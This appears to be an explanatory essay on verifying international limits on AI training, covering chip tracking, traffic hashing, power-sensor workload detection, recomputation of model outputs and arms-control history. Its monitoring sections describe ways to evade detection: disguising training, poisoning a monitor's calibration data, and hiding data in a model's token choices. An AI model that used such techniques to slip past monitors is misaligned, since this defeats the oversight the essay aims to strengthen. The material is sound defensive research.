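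Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million missing. The largest hidden cluster could then contain no more than about a million chips, but a tenth as many could train a model on the scale of Grok 4. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to the buildings that house them, although it looked only for large sites.

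The United States already has to find chips abroad to enforce its export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ways to do this in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Auditors can trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. This is cheap, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low because a determined smuggler can forge the papers. They rate site visits as highly effective, though these take a lot of staff time and a smuggler can stage them too. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of illegally sending servers to China and replacing them with dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant while inspectors were in the building. Inspectors therefore have to switch machines on as well as read their labels.

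In a cheaper method, an authority picks chip serial numbers at random and gives the owner a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. If a company has smuggled away 5 per cent of its chips, the probability that 100 requests include at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. The burden would be small, because data centres already replace chips that fail. The method would need some changes between rivals, because an American company would be very unlikely to send its best chips to the Chinese embassy, but both sides might accept a neutral depot.

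Chips can also help reveal their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rough version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own for a later generation of chips. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

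Timing a chip's replies to a server is not a fully reliable way to check its location. A chip stored in a warehouse cannot reply. An owner can delay replies to make a chip's position less certain, or use unusually fast links to distort estimates that assume ordinary internet speeds. Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone could extract the chip's secret key and put a different device near the server to answer in the chip's place.

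### How small a site can be and still be found

If the count misses some chips, someone has to find the building they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s or an equivalent number of other chips. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site that draws that much power fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or very large chillers, and only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to find, because one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

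There is little evidence for the 10-megawatt figure. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The figure also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records would help, because a data centre uses nearly the same power day and night. However, cryptocurrency mines do too, and the utilities that own the records may not cooperate.

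Whether a site of this size matters depends on what it could train. At the precision commonly used for training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose the owner gets 40 per cent of that in practice. In a 30-day month of about 2.6 million seconds, 10,000 chips would deliver

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

This is ten times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Other drafts set limits as high as 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit.

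| H100s | Power | From outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual cooling equipment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Like a shipping container | 10 months | 790 years |

Satellites are quite useful for verifying a limit of 10²⁷, because a site too small for them to notice could not exceed it in any reasonable time. If the limit were 10²⁴, a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed it in a month, so verification would depend almost entirely on having counted the chips. Different assumptions about utilisation or precision might change these times by a factor of about two, which would not alter this conclusion.

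### Recording what a cluster does

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they have to find out what it does. The operator's own software could report this, but the operator could falsify the reports. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the data that passes through a cluster's cables and the current that its chips draw, both of which an outsider can measure.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each batch of data that passes, the device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The operator keeps the data, and the inspecting government receives only the hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator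 has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 of these random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

Neither government would trust a processor built by the other. The United States might fear that a Chinese hashing chip was also passing on company secrets, and China might fear that an American one was computing false hashes. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem with optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light and contain no processor to tamper with. A splitter on the outgoing line gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes.

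The operator might also try to smuggle information out in the traffic itself. Every internet packet contains some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and a cheating operator could use them to encode a message. The device would overwrite them with random numbers that both sides produce together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal and combine them, so that neither can control the result. The device would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

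Large amounts of information can still leak through the answers that AI models give. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually has several reasonable choices for the next one. An operator who controls those choices can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get past the best current checks. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a large model in less than three days.

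The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the data centre, as long as the building had no other exit, such as a hidden radio link. It would not stop anyone from running the job. It exists only as a written design and a simulation, and nobody has yet tried to defeat the complete design. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100,000. Equipment built for other purposes already rewrites packets at the higher speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

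### What the current reveals

In each training step, the chip computes an answer, works out how each number in the model should change to improve that answer, and then updates the numbers. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so it draws less current. A chip that only answers users' questions (inference) never performs an update, so its current lacks these regular dips.

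For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program then distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

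They also tested whether a cheat could hide training, using 680 more recordings in which they disguised it in four ways. For three of the disguises, the program still detected training at least 99 per cent of the time, although it had seen only the other disguises beforehand. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, a light form of training that changes only a small set of added numbers. The program detected between 48 and 88 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in current raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

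*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the power, temperature and activity readings that Nvidia chips already report, so it needs no extra sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp object that the operator's software delivers those readings and could replay old ones from a permitted job. An external sensor avoids this, but someone has to install and guard it.

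These programs learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that instead learns what permitted work (inference and idling) looks like and flags anything different. This suits a claim such as "this cluster only runs existing models", because inspectors don't have to anticipate every way of cheating. In a day of tests on one H200 GPU, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among periods of inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

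An operator who can interfere with the recordings of permitted work can easily make the monitor miss hidden training. Kimpson used 340 five-second samples to set the level at which the alarm would sound. When he added 18 samples of training, the monitor missed every sample of the best-hidden training and raised no extra false alarms, so inspectors would have had no warning of the failure. It still caught undisguised training, so an ordinary test of the alarm would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and then test the monitor with well-hidden training.

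Kimpson's model had 168 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than the largest models. It also did not share its chip with dozens of other services, as a commercial model might. Each experiment used a single chip, but a real training run uses thousands, and no one has shown that the signal stays as clear when a sensor measures many chips at once.

### Recomputing a sample

A record is useful only if someone can tell whether it is true. The most direct test is to repeat a piece of work that the operator has declared on a trusted computer and compare the results. But the same AI model can give different results on the same input even when nobody is cheating. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and that order depends on the type of chip and how many other requests the chip is handling. In one experiment, a large Chinese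 model on its most predictable setting produced 80 different answers when given the same input 1,000 times.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to tell rounding from cheating. To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate a score, adds some random noise and takes the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise, and any disagreement must come from the scores. The verifier runs the operator's text through a trusted copy of the model and computes, for every token,

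gap = [s(v) + T × n(v)] − [s(c) + T × n(c)]

Here v is the token the verifier would have chosen, c is the token the operator claims, s is the score, n is the noise and T is a setting that controls how random the text is. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. Rounding can easily explain a gap between totals of 7.31 and 7.30, but not one between 7.31 and 4. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens.

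Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips. When the operator was honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When the operator secretly used a compressed version of the model, the verifier could detect it almost without error from 300 tokens. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. If the operator also sends a compressed summary of the model's internal calculations, the verifier can detect the same substitution from two tokens. The checks take fairly little computing time, because a computer can process finished text several times faster than it can generate it.

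The method worked less well when the verifier had to allow for different types of chip. With the largest model, the extra rounding differences hid a small change in the randomness setting, which the method detected reliably when both sides used the same equipment. An American verifier checking a model that runs on Chinese chips would face a bigger mismatch than any Karvonen and colleagues tested. The rounding problem may become smaller, however. Cankaya and colleagues note that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software meant to give exactly repeatable results on a leading model, with little loss of speed. If others adopted it, a verifier using identical equipment could require a perfect match, which would also prevent most of the leakage through the model's answers.

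Checking a claim about how a model was trained by repeating parts of the training is difficult. The operator would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training and list the data used between them. The verifier would then rerun the training between some of these copies to see whether each one leads to the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes this as a method that still needs basic research. It would also need a data centre that both governments considered secure enough to hold their companies' models.

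### Accounting for the rest of the time

Recomputation can show that a cluster did the work its operator declared, but not that it did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the verifier add up the time all the chips could have worked, subtract the time spent on work it has confirmed, and check whether the remainder is enough for a violation.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If the verifier can account for 97 per cent of them, 216,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At 40 per cent utilisation, those hours would deliver about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the 10²⁴ limit. An operator who saved up the unexplained time could reach the limit in the fourth month. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same 3 per cent would be enough for three forbidden runs every month. Larger clusters therefore need more exact accounting.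 Electric current sensors can help by showing when supposedly idle chips are working.

Verification also has to cover what stays in a chip's memory. An operator could finish an inspected job but leave a forbidden model on the chips and resume work on it after the inspection. To prove that nothing is left in a chip's memory, inspectors can fill it with random data and then ask for all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a chip that returns every bit has no room for anything else. The test works only if inspectors first disconnect all other storage the operator could use for the data or the model, including disks and neighbouring machines.

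Nvidia's chips already overwrite memory in their most secure mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that a dedicated security processor on the chip does the overwriting and accepts only signed commands, so other software cannot interfere. This protects one customer's data from the next customer. However, a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American company's account of what the processor had done, whereas the random-data test requires no such trust. Neither method rules out the operator having a copy of the model in another building.

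### What people can reveal

A secret AI project needs engineers, managers and data centre staff, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues therefore add three sources of evidence that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

A secret project is more likely to be reported when more people work on it. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. The true figures could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and punish those who talked. AI is also likely to reduce the number of staff. If AI systems do most of the research, there may be very few people left to report the project.

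Governments can make insiders more likely to disclose what they know. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reports on a government might instead need asylum for themselves and their family. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews, since it allows inspectors to question staff at the sites they visit. Lie detectors are less promising because scientists have not shown that they work reliably for this purpose, though Scher thinks even a weak signal might help investigators decide where to look.

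Intelligence agencies would watch other countries' AI programmes with or without an agreement. They can follow orders for chips, unexplained hiring and the movements of well-known researchers. Their evidence is hard to use in public, because a government that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out, and a third country may not believe the evidence.

### Putting the layers together

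Baker and colleagues combine the three human sources with three technical ones: security features built into the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. They argue that each of the six could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own. If three methods each missed 20 per cent of violations, and did so independently, a violation would escape all three less than 1 per cent of the time.

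Methods of checking claims about AI development would often fail together. Network taps, current sensors and recomputed samples of a cluster's work all depend on inspectors knowing that the cluster exists, so none of them would work at an undeclared site. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are more valuable than their uncertain success rate suggests, because they can fail for different reasons than these technical checks.

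Two companies have started testing parts of such a system on real equipment. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that its engineers are combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, and are also working on traffic hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. Amodo also hosted the H200s that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used. Lucid Computing has set up racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which should make the results more credible than a developer's own tests. Amodo's account describes the equipment and plans for both pilots but gives no results.

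Ansari rates hardware methods as deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" or speculative. The table uses Ansari's ratings for inspections, registries, location checks and recomputed training. The other ratings use the same scale and are based on the evidence for each method.

| Task | Method | Furthest point reached | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find chips | Inspections | In use for export controls | Deployable |
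| | Registry and location checks | Rough prototype on H100s | Near-term |
| | Satellite images | Finds open sites above about 10 MW | Deployable for large sites only |
| Record activity | Current sensors | Tests on single H200s | Near-term for one chip, R&D for a cluster |
| | Hashing all traffic | Design and simulation | R&D |
| Test the record | Recomputed inference | Tests on A100s and H200s, with a pilot under way | Near-term |
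| | Recomputed training | Outline protocols | R&D |
| | Proof of erasure | Work in progress at Amodo | R&D |
| Fill gaps | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Long use in other fields | Deployable, with uncertain success |

The verification methods that are ready now mostly locate equipment or rely on people. Methods that would show what a cluster did with its chips need more work. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. Governments that need an agreement sooner could make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors access. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors who can walk into a data centre do not need a chip that reports its own location.

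### What stays hard to check

Some problems would remain even if all these methods worked. One is that a training run no longer has to happen in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread over several continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Ten inconspicuous sites with 1,000 chips each could together do the work of a single site large enough for a satellite to find, though somewhat less efficiently.

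Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between AI chips. Groups of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the huge updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables without looking at any code. However, this limit becomes less effective each time researchers find a way to train with less communication, and they have been finding such ways quickly.

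Better algorithms also make hidden training sites harder to find, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If the amount halved every year, training that takes a month on 10,000 chips today would take a month on 1,250 chips in three years, and the site would no longer stand out in a satellite image. Governments could lower the limit on computing power to keep up, but they would then have to monitor many more buildings, companies and universities. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a verification system.

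Companies can also make a model more capable after its main training run, through post-training or by letting it work longer on each problem. In a common form of post-training, the model attempts a task many times and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that succeeded. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary inference on a current sensor. The adjustments still leave a trace, and recomputing a sample of the work should show that the model has changed. But an approved model could also write millions of worked solutions for a hidden site to use in distillation, and the declared cluster would pass every test because its operator had described its work accurately.

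Research ideas are harder still to control. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. Eight chips fit in one server, and no known method could find every such server in the world. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, which offers some protection. Researchers who want to be sure an idea works need a bigger cluster, which inspectors have a better chance of finding.

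To check research directly, inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including full-time auditors inside AI companies and programs that search a company's code for forbidden experiments. American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, but those inspectors work in their own country and look for faults in machinery. An inspector in an AI laboratory would have to recognise a forbidden idea in a researcher's notes, perhaps before the researcher knew whether it worked.

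## What inspection reveals beyond compliance

An inspector who searches a researcher's notes for a forbidden experiment also learns about the permitted ones. Governments have worried about this for as long as they have discussed inspections, and the worry may explain why they so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power for much less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, does not fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it. If the rival could enter any building at any hour, it would catch every violation at once and would not need trust.

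Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such access because it would also help the rival in a war or an arms race. Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will not reach an agreement, even when both would be better off with one.

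### A numerical example

Suppose state B promises not to build a certain weapon and state A inspects it. The numbers here are invented. Let t be the probability that the inspectors catch B if it cheats. B gains 60 by cheating undetected and loses 40 if caught, so cheating does not pay if

60(1 − t) ≤ 40t, which means t ≥ 0.6

Keeping the agreement is worth 50 to A. Attacking B would be worth only 20 without inspections, but inspectors who can detect more cheating also see more of B's defences, which raises the value of an attack to 20 + 40t. A will keep the agreement if

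20 + 40t ≤ 50, which means t ≤ 0.75

The two states can agree on any level of access that gives inspectors a 60 to 75 per cent chance of catching a violation. The table shows how easily that range can disappear.

| Situation | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| Inspectors see more secrets (an attack is worth 20 + 60t) | 60% | 50% | No |
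| Cheating is more tempting (B gains 160) | 80% | 75% | No |
| Cheating is more tempting, but inspectors see no other secrets | 80% | 100% | Yes |

The last row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to cheat and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so A would risk nothing by signing.

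In Coe and Vaynman's model, an "attack" is any costly response, including sanctions or an arms build-up. For AI, the most likely response is that the inspecting government would copy what it saw. Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both sides can arm and inspect each other, but they assume that enough access would always expose cheating. It probably would not expose AI research that needs only eight chips, so some AI agreements could fail because cheating goes undetected, even if no government objected to inspections.

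### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing the UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide.

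Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could hardly miss it. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted, partly because of what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors might have shown the French how little that promise was worth.

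In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors looking for banned missiles in Europe should be able to go anywhere at any time. American officials later decided they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The INF Treaty gave inspectors much narrower access, and they used a neutron detector to determine whether a missile was a banned type without learning how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals' objections were mostly about hiding waste and incompetence. A trade-off between inspection and secrecy that looks severe can therefore ease when leaders reconsider what they would lose by allowing inspections.

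Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that both sides must be willing to strike a deal before the espionage problem matters. Coe and Vaynman believe that fully open inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, but this is hard to test because Washington also wanted Saddam gone.

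### Where AI data centres fall

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used as weapons and explains much of the difference with two variables. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

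| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Inspectors have to go inside an enrichment plant to tell whether it is enriching uranium for power stations or bombs. But they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft, and most governments have let them in. Space technology is a harder case. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s both armies and shipping companies used satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons.

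Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone" as anti-satellite weapons and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable, a forecast they base on other technologies. But they are mainly concerned with the software inside military systems, which most proposals would not have inspectors check. Their comparison also leaves out components and means of production, and so would exclude AI chips.

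Nobody outside a data centre can tell whether the model in training will plan deliveries or air strikes. Under a limit on all large training runs, inspectors would only have to distinguish large runs from other work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell military ones from civilian ones. The ban would have been easier to check, but it would also have eliminated civilian lorries. A compute limit is a milder measure of the same kind. It is easier to verify because it makes no exception for peaceful work, but it therefore restricts more useful work.

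Civilian and military uses of computing can be hard to separate. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who measured how the cluster used its chips could also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

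Under a limit on size, a data centre is most like a warship, because both are fairly easy to distinguish and deeply integrated. But foreign governments could verify the naval treaties without boarding a ship, whereas a satellite that finds a data centre cannot measure the training run inside it.

Governments could agree to make their data centres easier to inspect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes rules that required states to build certain weapons so that they were easy to tell apart, or to open the roofs of buildings so satellites could see inside. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If the armed forces moved their work to separate buildings, inspectors could enter the commercial ones more safely, but the military buildings would then be the obvious place for a forbidden training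 run. The 2015 agreement with Iran accepted a similar gap. Inspectors monitored nuclear plants closely but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

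Neither number came from science. Suppose 50 tremors a year looked suspicious, one of them was a bomb, and inspectors chose at random. Three visits would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the bomb, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better than chance, but no calculation could show that one number was enough and the other was not. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

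Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, who argues that instruments set the range of reasonable opinion and politicians decide what counts as "adequate" within it. One dispute concerned bombs exploded in huge underground caverns, which do muffle the seismic signal. Opponents of a test ban assumed that the Soviet Union could dig such a cavern and contain the explosion without anyone noticing, while supporters stressed how difficult this would be and what would happen if the Soviets were caught. The scientific evidence could not settle how much risk to accept.

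Coe and Vaynman see domestic politics as less fundamental. They think hawks can block agreements only because thorough inspections are dangerous, and that an inspection both thorough and safe would leave hawks without an argument. But the long dispute over the size of Soviet tests gives some support to Gallagher, since American officials kept making accusations after better corrections were available. Domestic politics can also help agreements. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

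An AI agreement would lead to similar arguments about how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, and how reliably. Any such agreement already has determined opponents in Washington, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who wrote *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

### How secrecy and doubt feed each other

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size, and a joint secretariat would check records from the chips. Even a series of dull records might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and reports of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also keep the data and reanalyse it in five years with better AI.

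A government that fears inspectors will spy on it will hand over less data, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Critics on the other side use this doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof, which requires giving inspectors more access. The demand makes the first government more afraid of spying, so it restricts access further. Better AI speeds up this cycle, because a program that can find a forbidden run in the records can also find other secrets in them.

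If critics raised the required detection rate from 60 to 80 per cent in the starting case of the numerical example, the agreement would become impossible, although neither state had become more hostile and no instrument had failed. If better analysis also raised the value of an attack to 20 + 60t, B could safely allow only 50 per cent.

Daley's loop is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how strong it is. The missile talks of the 1980s show that the loop can stop. The Americans reduced their demands once they had thought about Soviet inspectors in their own factories. This reciprocity restrains officials who must protect secrets as well as catch cheats, but not a politician who wants the talks to fail and can complain one month that inspections are too weak and the next that they are too intrusive.

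### Ways to reveal less

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) hopes that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets. Such tools would need what Daley calls "filterability", which means that the inspected side can separate the answer about compliance from everything else and check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A filter need not be perfect. In the second row of the table, where an attack is worth 20 + 60t, removing a sixth of what the inspections give away would be just enough to make an agreement possible.

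To verify that a country is dismantling real warheads and not dummies, inspectors have to measure the warheads without learning how they work. Nuclear scientists have worked on this problem for decades, but according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks has kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years.

One solution is to make the inspector's reading the same for every genuine warhead. Suppose a beam of neutrons passing through a real warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another. The owner secretly loads the detectors with 700 and 300 counts beforehand, so that both finish at 1,000. The inspector sees two equal totals and learns nothing about the design, but a dummy would produce unequal totals. To prevent the owner from loading the detectors to suit a dummy, the owner must prepare two sets, and the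 inspector chooses at random which to use on the suspect item and which on a warhead already known to be real. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that demonstrated key parts of the method. Cheating is also risky for the owner, because unequal totals can reveal information about the object.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a secure computer that examines a company's records and gives the inspectors only a yes or no. Baker and colleagues favour this approach to limit leaks. But inspectors can combine answers that are harmless on their own to learn something sensitive. If they could ask whether a training run was above any size they chose, 20 answers would place it in one of about a million size bands. The two governments would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

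Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He says this work demonstrates a method but does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. The necessary hardware is also immature. Ansari finds that the protected areas on today's chips are better suited to checking a single chip than to proving what happened in a full training run.

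A government may be willing to reveal its sites eventually but not all at once. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that the government commit to a complete, encrypted list at the start, then open the entries one by one as relations improve. The government could not alter the list later. If a rival's satellite found an unfamiliar data centre, the government could open the entry for that site to prove that it had declared it from the beginning. This would be most useful for military data centres, since many commercial ones are already public knowledge.

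Rivals could also build the inspection equipment together. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers would check models and records in private. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the building before bringing some of its companies' most valuable property there. Other designs, such as Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-hashing device, are meant to work without hardware that both sides trust. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the operator also has to show that permitted work can account for the data leaving a cluster.

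A neutral inspectorate could see everything and report only violations. Coe and Vaynman think this would avoid the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the inspectors were honest and that no spies had joined them, and Iraq had good reason to suspect that spies had. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues report in *Who Watches?* that adversaries have nevertheless relied on international bodies disproportionately often. The draft treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give up much of the advantage of a neutral inspectorate, because its joint technical body would have to pass on everything it learned, unfiltered.

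Governments can test these methods before they agree on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley would like AI engineers, chip makers and government agencies to do similar work in much shorter cycles, perhaps unofficially at first. They would measure what sensitive information each method reveals as well as what it can detect. A panel with access to secrets could study ways of cheating and publish only its conclusions and margins of error, so that critics would have to address tested figures.

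The nuclear experts' success was only technical. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

### When access reassures and when it alarms

Safer inspections would also make a refusal more informative. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse an inspection 90 per cent of the time. If the inspection would expose military secrets, an honest state might refuse 60 per cent of the time, so a refusal should raise the estimate only to about 27 per cent. If it would expose almost nothing except cheating, an honest state might refuse only 5 per cent of the time, and a refusal should raise the estimate to about 82 per cent. An essay on the forum LessWrong states the principle in its title, *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*. Saddam's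 refusals were much closer to the first case, but American officials treated them like the second.

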